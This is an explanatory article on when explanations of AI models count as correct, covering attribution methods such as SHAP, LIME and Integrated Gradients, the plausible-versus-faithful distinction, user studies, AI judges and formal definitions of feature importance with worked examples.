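# When Is an Explanation of an AI Model Correct? Formal Definitions and How to Test Them

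## Explanations of AI models and what it means to call one correct

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gave a particular output, or of how it produces outputs in general. The field that develops methods for explaining models is called explainable AI or interpretability. It exists because the most accurate models are often too complex for anyone to read directly, but the people who rely on them still have to make decisions. A doctor has to accept or reject a diagnosis, and a bank has to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. An explanation helps with such decisions only if it is correct, and what makes it correct depends on the kind of explanation and what it explains.

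### The model, its training data and the world

A trained model is a function that takes an input made up of features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns an output $f(x)$. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network for critical-care patients that uses features such as age and pre-existing conditions to predict whether a patient will die. The prediction is the output, and what actually happens to the patient is the target. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are close to the targets in a set of past cases, called the training data. Even in a very accurate model, the output and the target are different things, and it is easy to mistake a statement about one for a statement about the other.

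The parameters of a simple model can serve as an explanation of it. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) fits a straight line to data from Portuguese schools, predicting a student's mathematics grade from the grade in Portuguese. The slope of 0.77 means that the predicted mathematics grade is 0.77 points higher for each additional point in Portuguese. A three-layer neural network with all the available features cuts the mean squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, but its weights can't be interpreted this way. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights. Philosophers call such models opaque, and *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI systems produce the outputs they do.

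Someone who asks why the critical-care network gave a patient a high risk may want to know whether the output would have been lower for a younger patient with the same other features. They may also want to know whether older patients died more often in the hospital records used for training, or whether a different drug would improve this patient's chances. The first question is about the network, the second is about the training data, and the third is about the world that the records describe. An answer to one may not answer the others. The network may not use age even though older patients died more often, because another feature carries the same information. A drug may be associated with deaths in the records only because doctors give it to the sickest patients. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore separate auditing a model from using it to learn about a real-world phenomenon, and they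 find that interpretability research often conflates these goals.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows in a small experiment that two versions of the same explanation method can disagree about a feature the model never receives. The researchers trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index (BMI), then scored the importance of all five measurements with both versions. One gave BMI a score of zero, as expected, while the other gave it some of the credit because BMI correlates with features the model does use.

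Chen and colleagues call the zero "true to the model" and the credit "true to the data", and they argue that the choice between them should depend on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the output of this bank's model. On real loan data, resetting the features ranked highest by the true-to-the-model scores lowered the predicted risk of default far more than resetting those ranked highest by the true-to-the-data scores. A biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a drug cares little about one particular model. In a test with 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them, the true-to-the-data scores identified more of the 40. However, Freiesleben and colleagues stress that, without further assumptions, such scores show only associations, not causes.

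### Kinds of explanation

The scores in that experiment are an attribution, a list with one number per feature, meant to show how much that feature mattered. A global attribution describes the whole model, so age gets a single score for the entire critical-care network. A local attribution explains one output, so age gets a separate score for each patient.

A rationale is a subset of the features, given without scores as the reason for an output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) observe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that people often obtain a rationale by taking the few highest-scoring features of an attribution.

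A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the general form: if certain features had had different values and everything else had stayed the same, the model would have returned a different result. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. For a refused loan, the explanation might be that the bank's system would have approved the applicant if their income had been higher.

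Attributions, rationales and counterfactuals explain a model in terms of its inputs and outputs, while circuit explanations describe the computation inside it. A circuit is a part of a neural network that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. Finding out what a part does is harder than seeing what activates it. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues cite one unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

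Language models can also write explanations in words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares forms of explanation on a fact-checking task. The model must check a claim about the Rodney King riots and the most populous county in the USA against a passage of evidence. An explanation that highlights important words might mark "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A natural language explanation is a free-text justification of the verdict, which may include information that is not in the input. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Researchers introduced it mainly to get better answers, and its use as an explanation was a by-product.

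### Four ways of scoring features

Much of the debate about correctness concerns attributions, and four methods come up again and again.

The gradient is the slope of the output in each feature at the given input,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

that is, how fast the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay put. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe it as the natural counterpart, for a deep network, of the coefficients in a linear model.

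*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method makes many altered copies of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with few terms, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the scores. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

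Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the features are the players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. In words: add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders.

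A model normally needs a value for every feature, however, so we have to define what it means for a feature to be absent. One option is to choose a reference input $x'$, called a baseline, and give each absent feature its baseline value, so that $v(S) = f(x_S; x'_{N \setminus S})$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the Shapley values computed this way Baseline Shapley. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define SHAP using the model's expected output given the features in $S$, or $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S]$. The two BMI scores differ because of a choice like this, since BMI gets credit when the average preserves the correlations in the data and none when it ignores them.

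Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, also compares the input with a baseline. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

For an image the baseline might be an entirely black picture.

### One function, several sets of scores

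The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \cdot x_2$ outputs 6 at the input $(2, 3)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$.

The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$ and the slope in $x_2$ is $x_1$, so the gradient is $(3, 2)$.

The Shapley values average over only two orders here. If $x_1$ arrives first, the output goes from $f(0,0) = 0$ to $f(2,0) = 0$, and $x_1$ adds nothing. If $x_1$ arrives second, the output goes from $f(0,3) = 0$ to $f(2,3) = 6$, and $x_1$ adds 6. The average is 3. The same reasoning gives 3 for $x_2$, so the scores are $(3, 3)$.

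For Integrated Gradients, the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where the slope is $3\alpha$ in $x_1$ and $2\alpha$ in $x_2$. The scores are again $(3, 3)$, because $2\int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 3$ and $3\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3$.

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two methods agree whenever the model is a plain product of its features or a weighted sum of such products. Squaring one feature can make them differ. For $x_1 \cdot x_2^2$ at the same input and baseline, the output is 18, and the paper's formulas give $(9, 9)$ for Baseline Shapley but $(6, 12)$ for Integrated Gradients.

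Whether $x_1$ matters more than $x_2$ in the product $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ depends on what importance means. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 increases the output by 0.3, while raising $x_2$ from 3 to 3.1 increases it by 0.2, so $(3, 2)$ is exactly right for small changes and $(3, 3)$ is wrong. If the scores are meant to divide the total of 6 between the features, $(3, 3)$ works but $(3, 2)$ falls 1 short. If importance means how much of the output would disappear if a feature were zero, the right scores are $(6, 6)$, because setting either feature to zero removes the whole 6. The scores can also depend on the baseline. With $(1, 1)$ in place of $(0, 0)$, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give $(2, 3)$, which correctly divides the rise from 1 to 6 and ranks $x_2$ higher.

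We cannot call any of these pairs wrong until someone specifies what the numbers mean. Haufe and colleagues argue more generally that it is unreasonable to call a list of numbers an explanation without giving the numbers a well-defined formal interpretation. A correctness criterion supplies that interpretation by formally stating what must be true for an explanation of a given kind to be right, such as "the score of each feature equals the rate at which the output changes with that feature".

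### Plausible, faithful and correct

People who evaluate explanations often check whether an explanation looks convincing rather than whether it is correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates these two properties, which earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the people who read it, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Suppose engineers train a text generator on explanations written by humans and use it to justify a model's decisions. The generator will produce plausible text, but nothing in its training makes that text reflect how the model decided.

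Jacovi and Goldberg's most troubling case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome here. Asking the judge to rate the explanation would not expose the problem. Anyone who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

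Faithfulness is ambiguous because "reasoning process" can refer to the model's behaviour or to its internal computation. One network might multiply $x_1$ by $x_2$ directly, while another computes $\frac{1}{4}\bigl[(x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2\bigr]$. Their outputs agree on every input, so the gradient, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are the same for both. But the claim that some part of the network squares the sum of the features is true only of the second. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness by the model's behaviour on a particular input, and find that even under this narrower definition, whether an explanation counts as faithful depends on what one takes it to claim. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies the model and will therefore deviate from it somewhere, so the practical question is whether the explanation is faithful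 enough for its use.

An explanation is correct if what it claims is true, whether the claim is about the model, the training data or the world. Faithfulness is correctness about the model only. In the loan example, it may be true that the bank's system would have approved the applicant at a higher income, even though a higher income would do nothing to make this applicant repay. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* acknowledges that such statements describe the system's "beliefs", which need not reflect reality.

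Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) found in *Evolving Explanations* that an explanation can be faithful to a model even when the model fits its data poorly. Their models were short formulas that a search program had fitted to data. One language model described a formula in words, and a second tried to reconstruct it from the description alone. The description passed if the original and reconstructed formulas gave nearly the same outputs on 200 test inputs. On one dataset, the fitted formulas accounted for only 12 to 30 per cent of the variation in the target, yet 90 per cent of the runs ended with a description that passed.

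On another dataset, the search program returned the formula $x_1 \cdot x_2$, which fitted almost perfectly, and every run produced a passing description. However, the data came from a longer formula, $\sqrt{x_0^2 + (x_1 x_2 - 1/(x_1 x_3))^2}$. A description of the fitted formula can be entirely faithful, but a reader who took it as a description of how the data were generated would not learn that they also depend on $x_0$ and $x_3$.

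## Why a convincing explanation is not enough, and what to specify first

People can reject a correct explanation or accept a wrong one. Haufe and colleagues describe a radiologist who would probably trust an AI system's cancer diagnosis if told that it was based on tissue the radiologist had also identified as cancerous. This agreement shows only that the explanation fits the radiologist's beliefs. An explanation method would pass the same check if it always pointed to suspicious-looking tissue, regardless of what the model did.

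A correct explanation can also look wrong, because models pick up patterns that people don't know about. *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, an article from the Berlin AI research institute BIFOLD, describes image classifiers that recognised horses partly by a source tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Someone who knows what horses look like might dismiss an explanation that pointed to the tag. Researchers could test that explanation by editing the pictures, whether or not anyone found it convincing. When they removed the tag, the classifiers no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the output changed from car to horse.

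People often seem to accept wrong explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. It also cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions together with explanations, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias. Haufe and colleagues add that people may adjust their beliefs to fit a wrong explanation, which makes their later judgments even less reliable.

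### What user studies measure

Researchers can test explanations by measuring whether they help people make better decisions, rather than by asking for opinions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with university students.

In the first, explanations of an AI system's answers made people more confident but no more accurate. The 27 participants worked on visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer each time. The explanation was either a rationale written by a language model or a heatmap of the image regions that affected the output. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Average confidence, on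 a five-point scale, changed little after the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

The second experiment divided 100 people into five groups of 20, one of which had no AI help. Each person solved ten puzzles, and the AI's answer was wrong on four of them. The researchers measured error recovery, the share of these wrong answers that people rejected in favour of the right one. It was 16.2 per cent for people who saw a language model's explanation and 37.5 per cent for people who saw the probability the AI assigned to each option. The test for any difference among the four AI-assisted groups gave p = .055, slightly above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. The two groups also saw answers from different AI models, so they differed in more than the form of help.

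The third experiment, with 80 people and logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, had the opposite result. Error recovery was highest with a language model's explanations, at 47.5 per cent, compared with 35.0 per cent with probabilities and 27.5 per cent with the AI's answer alone. People who saw these explanations got 72.5 per cent of the questions right, while the AI got 60 per cent. This time the differences between groups were clearly significant.

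None of the experiments tested whether an explanation was true of the model. Error recovery depends on whether the AI's answer is right, and a good argument about a law-test question can help people judge that without describing the model. In the third experiment, one group saw rationales written by human experts and taken from a study published in 2021. The AI answers came from ChatGPT-5, so the rationales could not have described how it reached them. Error recovery in this group was still 36.2 per cent, somewhat higher than with the answer alone.

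People's ratings of their own understanding were also a poor guide to how often they recovered from errors. Those who saw a language model's explanations recovered about three times as often on the law-test questions as on the puzzles, but rated their understanding only slightly higher, at 4.40 out of 5 compared with 4.10.

### AI models as judges

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as judges instead. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP and LIME, on eight qualities such as clarity and usefulness for action. They then asked 48 people to rate explanations of predictions about whether one telecoms customer would leave. The main comparison used four text explanations. Averaging each explanation's ratings on each quality gave 32 pairs of human and AI scores, with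 a rank correlation of .693.

This number measures agreement, and two judges can agree and both be wrong. Some of the agreement may also come from differences between the qualities being rated rather than between individual explanations. Across the study, GPT-5.4's ratings averaged 5.70 out of 7 for clarity but 2.89 for usefulness for action. If people also tend to rate explanations higher for clarity than for usefulness, the two sets of ratings will correlate even if neither judge can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Within single qualities, the correlations ranged from −.894 to 1.000, but each is based on only four explanations.

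One of the eight qualities was faithfulness. The prompt asked how closely the explanation reflected the model's real reasoning, but GPT-5.4 saw only the explanation and a description of the task, the model type, the output and some feature values. It could not run the model to check. For SHAP and LIME, the researchers compared these ratings with a score that removes features in order of their claimed importance and measures how much the output changes. The correlation was −.127, so the two can hardly both be good measures of faithfulness. (Feature-removal scores have problems of their own, so this does not show which one is at fault.)

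GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings correlated much more strongly (up to .749) with stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. But a method that gave age the highest score for every patient would be perfectly stable and could still be wrong. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues caution that the correlation may partly reflect SHAP's higher scores on both measures, and they present AI ratings as a supplement to human studies and technical tests. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that plausible explanations can mislead AI judges, as they can people.

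### When the method defines the problem

Since approval can't establish that an explanation is correct, we need a separate definition of correctness. Haufe and colleagues argue that the field mostly lacks one because researchers typically design an algorithm before defining what it should find, then demonstrate its uses on datasets and models of their choice. In one of their examples, LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues specified how to compute the scores but not which features would be the correct ones to highlight, so the algorithm itself became the definition of importance. A sorting algorithm, by contrast, can be wrong, because we can define a sorted list without mentioning the algorithm.

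Without an independent definition of a correct explanation, it is hard to tell whether a method works or only looks good on the examples its developers chose. Measures of faithfulness also rank methods differently, so developers can choose one that favours their method. Testing on real datasets doesn't solve this, because nobody knows the right explanation for them. Wrong explanations may be especially hard to spot in images. Haufe and colleagues cite a controlled study in which explanation methods favoured visually striking features whether or not these carried information about the target, and even when the features were absent from the training data.

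Their alternative is a process with six steps:

1. Find out what users and other stakeholders need to know in the particular use case.
2. Turn those needs into formal requirements and a precisely defined explanation problem.
3. Design a method that solves this problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data for which the right explanation is known.
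6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

The second step is the hardest to check because a proof can show that a method meets a formal requirement, but not that the requirement captures what people wanted to know. Haufe and colleagues admit this and recommend that teams from several disciplines and professions agree on the formalisation. Human judgment therefore still helps define the requirement. An applicant may be unable to tell whether an explanation is true of a model, but is well placed to say what they wanted to find out.

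### Three questions about one hiring model

Haufe and colleagues point out that a regulator may want to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model, while a developer may want to know which features the model uses so as to remove the rest. A rejected applicant will probably want to know what to change. To see how far apart these questions are, suppose a company predicts work performance with the formula

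$$f = 3t + 2e - g,$$

where $t$ is a test score, $e$ is years of experience and $g$ is years out of work. The company also feeds in the applicant's sex, but training has given it a weight of zero. An applicant needs a score of 20 for an interview. One applicant has $t = 4$, $e = 3$ and $g = 2$, and so scores $12 + 6 - 2 = 16$.

With a baseline of zero for every feature, Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both assign 12 points to the test, 6 to experience, −2 to time out of work and 0 to sex. These scores correctly divide the 16 points among the features, but they are not enough to answer any of the three people's questions.

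The developer needs to know whether a feature can be removed without changing any output. Formally, we can call a feature unused if $f(x) = f(x')$ for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in that feature. The formula shows that sex is unused by this definition. The attribution alone would not show this, because a feature that scores zero for one applicant could still affect the output for others.

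The regulator could adopt the same criterion, and the model would pass. But suppose the women who apply have spent two more years out of work than the men, on average, and are otherwise similar. Their average score is then 2 points lower, so the model would fail if the regulator instead required men and women to have the same average score. Both criteria are precise, and the choice between them depends on what the law means by an undue effect. Haufe and colleagues note that even when a model does use sex, the reason may be that sex carries information about performance or helps remove an irrelevant signal from another feature.

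The applicant needs to know the easiest change from $x$ to some $x'$ with $f(x') \geq 20$ that involves only things they can change. Either two more years of experience or two more points on the test would be enough. The model also gives higher scores to people who spent less time out of work, but the applicant can't change how long they have already been out of work.

The applicant may also want to know whether preparing for the test would make them better at the job. Even complete information about $f$ can't answer this, because the answer depends on facts about the world outside the model.

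### How often researchers define the objective

In *Position*, a paper calling for better foundations for the field, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common these problems are. They collected 617 explainability papers from the 2023 and 2024 editions of three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

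| What the papers contained | Share of 617 papers |
|---|---|
| A new explanation method | 77% |
| A claimed evaluation of faithfulness | 56% |
| A new evaluation measure | about 17% |
| A formal definition of the explanation's objective | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

Taken at face value, the figures imply that at least 45 per cent of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness without formally defining what their explanations were for. But the figures are rough. The researchers checked only 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them, so the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. Gemini also recorded only what the papers claimed, not how good their evaluations were.

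Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen (44.1 per cent) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number compared explanations with expert knowledge, which is the radiologist's check. Only 35.3 per cent used quantitative measures, and 23.5 per cent either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Their reasons for choosing a method included ease of implementation or documentation (52.9 per cent), popularity (47.1 per cent) and rigorous research (29.4 per cent).

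Even so, about three-quarters found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to take part. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

### Do explanations need formal criteria?

Deep learning is a counterexample to the idea that definitions must come first. Researchers found network designs and training algorithms that worked well before they had a theory of why, and explanation methods might develop in the same way. These methods have already had some successes. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a case where they helped reveal that a model relied on a watermark in images.

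Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress because everyone could see predictions improve on shared benchmarks. Explanation research has no such signal, so they expect more methods to add to the confusion. They don't ask researchers to stop developing methods, and they are less strict than Haufe and colleagues about definitions. They accept one that isn't purely mathematical if it specifies what is being explained and to whom, and if an experiment could refute the claims that follow from it.

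This standard seems reasonable. A poorly defined method can still suggest where to look. In the horse example, it does not matter how the researchers came to suspect the source tag, because they could test the claim that the output depends on it.

#### Usefulness and truth

Some would say that an explanation's truth matters less than whether it helps people. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the purpose of an explanation is to make a model or decision understandable to the people it concerns. Páez agrees with Haufe and colleagues that explanation methods need a well-defined goal, but thinks that defining it requires an account of what it means to understand a model.

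Truth alone is not enough. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual explanation that is perfectly faithful but requires someone to change their age. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on the written reasoning of language models, adds that a faithful explanation of a wrong output does not ensure that the user will reject the output.

Whether an explanation must be true depends on its use. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, but make an exception when someone only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. The law-test experiment fits this exception because its explanations were useful if they helped people find the right answer. But if a regulator is checking a hiring model for discrimination, a false explanation that satisfied the regulator would defeat the purpose of the check. Cohen and colleagues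 also found opposite results on puzzles and law-test questions, which suggests that usefulness has to be measured separately for each task.

#### Simplifications that are partly false

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong", because they replace a complex model with a simpler account. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, responds that science is full of deliberate distortions, which philosophers call idealisations. For example, the ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they did not interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature.

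Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplification attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed it. On the account of idealisation that Sullivan uses, we may distort only what makes no difference to what we want to explain. Philosophers disagree about whether the false parts of an idealisation contribute to understanding or are merely convenient, but on either view the distortion must not change the answer.

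The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ shows how this applies to attributions. If we start at $(2, 3)$ and change the features by $a$ and $b$, the output is

$$f(2 + a,\, 3 + b) = 6 + 3a + 2b + ab.$$

A gradient-based explanation keeps $6 + 3a + 2b$ and drops $ab$. If both features rise by 0.1, it predicts 6.5, and the true output is 6.51. If both fall to zero, it predicts −6, and the true output is 0. Dropping $ab$ does little harm when the changes are small, but it can make the prediction badly wrong when they are large.

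We can tell which case we are in only if someone has specified the range of changes and the error they will accept. Idealised explanations therefore still need a correctness criterion, but it should include a tolerance. In Sullivan's own analysis, both attributions and counterfactual explanations often fail as idealisations.

#### Reducing explanation to causation

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that the right criterion already exists, because every question about explanation is a question about causes. Karimi's ground truth is a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and outside influences, together with the probabilities of those influences. The model determines what we would observe, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

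Karimi sorts questions about explanations into six types, covering the data, the model and individual decisions. Karimi proves that, under standard assumptions, the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six, and also that it is necessary, meaning that any other model gives a wrong answer to at least one.

The second theorem is weaker than it sounds. It assumes that the six types of question can together distinguish any two causal models, so it follows almost immediately that a wrong model must fail on at least one of them. It also applies only to someone who wants answers to all six. The developer of the hiring model can see from the formula that sex is unused without knowing what causes good work performance, whereas the applicant who asks whether preparing for the test would make them better at the job does need causal knowledge.

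That knowledge is hard to get because different causal structures can produce exactly the same observed dependencies, and unmeasured common causes can make one variable seem to influence another. Karimi acknowledges that the proposal means "trading one hard problem for another", but defends the true causal model as an ideal to approximate. Karimi also accepts that explanations based on correlations may suffice for spotting patterns or biases, and that how much causal knowledge is needed depends on the stakeholder's objective, so the objective still has to be stated first.

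#### Replacing the field

Afroogh and colleagues, who include both Haufe and Karimi, go further and argue that trying to reform explainable AI may make its confusions worse. They criticize explanations produced after the fact to give end users well-founded trust in complex models. In their view, a detailed explanation may be faithful but too complicated for users, while a simple one is understandable but misleading. They argue that if a simple explanation were completely faithful, the model would not have been a black box.

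This argument is more convincing against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model than against a single, limited claim. For example, "With two more years of experience, this applicant would have got an interview" can be exactly true of an enormous neural network, and anyone who can run the network can check it.

Instead of such explanations, Afroogh and colleagues want experts to test and certify what AI systems produce. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Certification may be enough for a doctor deciding whether to rely on a diagnostic system, but it would not tell the rejected applicant what to change. The proposal also allows technical analysis of how models work, which they call model-centred interpretability, and the results of that analysis can be right or wrong like any other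 explanation.

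## Defining when an input feature matters

The developer of the hiring model considered a feature unused if changing it never changed an output. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) extends this idea to every kind of feature importance by defining exactly what it means for a feature not to matter, much as a statistician testing a drug first defines "no effect". For each kind, a feature that fits the definition is null, and any other feature matters in that sense.

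### What it means for a feature not to matter

Write $x_{-j}$ for all the features except feature $j$. Three of the definitions concern only the model's function $f$. Feature $j$ is globally null if some function $g$ satisfies

$$f(x) = g(x_{-j}) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

so the output never depends on it. It is locally null at an input if the same holds for all inputs close to that one, and pointwise null if the slope $\partial f / \partial x_j$ is zero there. A globally null feature is also locally null, and a locally null feature is also pointwise null, but the reverse can fail. If a bank's model adds risk only for debts above 10,000 dollars, debt is locally null for an applicant who owes 4,000, though not globally. The function $f(x) = x^2$ has zero slope at $x = 0$, yet any change in $x$ changes the output.

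The other definitions concern the target $Y$ and the population that the cases come from. A feature is marginally null if it carries no information about the target when considered alone:

$$I(X_j; Y) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which learning the feature reduces uncertainty about the target. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A feature is conditionally null if it tells nothing new to someone who already knows all the other features:

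$$I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}) = 0.$$

For the risk-based definition, we choose a class of models and a loss, which measures prediction error. Let $R^*$ be the lowest expected loss that any model in the class can reach with all the features, and $R^*_{-j}$ the lowest without feature $j$. Feature $j$ is null if $R^*_{-j} = R^*$, meaning we could drop it, retrain and predict just as well.

Finally, a feature is causally null if setting it to one value or another makes no difference to the distribution of the target:

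$$P(Y \mid do(X_j = a)) = P(Y \mid do(X_j = b)) \quad \text{for all } a, b.$$

The symbol $do$ means that someone sets the feature to a value instead of merely observing it.

### A copy, an exclusive-or and a blood test

Suppose $X_1$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The target is $Y = X_1$, and $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, like a lab result that a hospital stores in two columns. Either feature alone determines $Y$, so each carries 1 bit of information about it. Once one is known, the other adds 0 bits. Both features therefore matter marginally, but neither matters conditionally on the other. Dropping one leaves accuracy at 100 per cent, while dropping both reduces it to 50 per cent.

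The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ are both always right, but $X_2$ is globally null in the first and $X_1$ is globally null in the second. Features that are nearly copies of each other cause a similar problem in practice. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of strongly correlated features can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once, because the order of importance can be reversed between equally good models. Retraining with a different random seed can reverse a ranking up to half the time, and they found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

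Now let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits, and let $Y$ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. If only one input is known, $Y$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each input alone provides 0 bits of information about $Y$. Once $X_2$ is known, $X_1$ determines $Y$ and provides 1 bit. A model must therefore use both inputs to predict $Y$ better than chance.

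In this example, whether $X_1$ matters under the risk-based definition depends on the class of models. A flexible model loses all its predictive power if we drop $X_1$. A linear model can't represent an exclusive-or, so its best prediction is 0.5 with or without $X_1$, and $X_1$ is null for that class.

Setting $X_1$ to 1 instead of 0 flips the target in every case, but half the population has $Y = 1$ either way, so $X_1$ is causally null by the formula above. Raskutti and colleagues nevertheless list features of this kind as causally relevant in their simulations. That classification makes sense if we hold the other feature fixed while intervening, but it doesn't follow from their formula.

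The third case is a measurement that predicts a disease without causing it. In a simplified blood test from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, which raises the average glucose reading from 109 to 149. Their equation implies that a patient with a reading of 149 has diabetes with a probability of about 91 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent at a reading of 109. But if a doctor raised someone's reading to 149 with an infusion of glucose, the probability would remain 15 per cent. (The reading also depends on what the patient ate for breakfast, which makes breakfast a suppressor variable, a feature that helps prediction but carries no information about the target alone.)

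| Definition | $X_2$, a copy of $X_1$ | Either bit of an exclusive-or | Glucose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional (global) | Depends on the model | Matters in any model that beats guessing | Matters in any model that beats guessing |
| Marginal | Matters (1 bit) | Null (0 bits) | Matters |
| Conditional | Null (0 bits) | Matters (1 bit) | Matters |
| Risk-based, flexible models | Null | Matters | Matters |
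| Causal | Null, if $X_2$ only records $X_1$ | Null by the formula | Null |

### When the definitions agree

Raskutti and colleagues prove that the functional and conditional definitions agree if the function determines the target exactly and varies smoothly with the feature, and if the other features never determine that feature. Duplicate features violate the last condition. If $X_2 = X_1$, the function $f = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ uses both features, though each is conditionally null.

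Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, show that the two verdicts still agree when the target is noisy, if the noise is added to the function and is independent of the features. They can disagree if a feature affects the noise. For example, if $X_1$ sets the average of the target and $X_2$ sets its spread, the best prediction of the average ignores $X_2$, but $X_2$ still carries information about the target.

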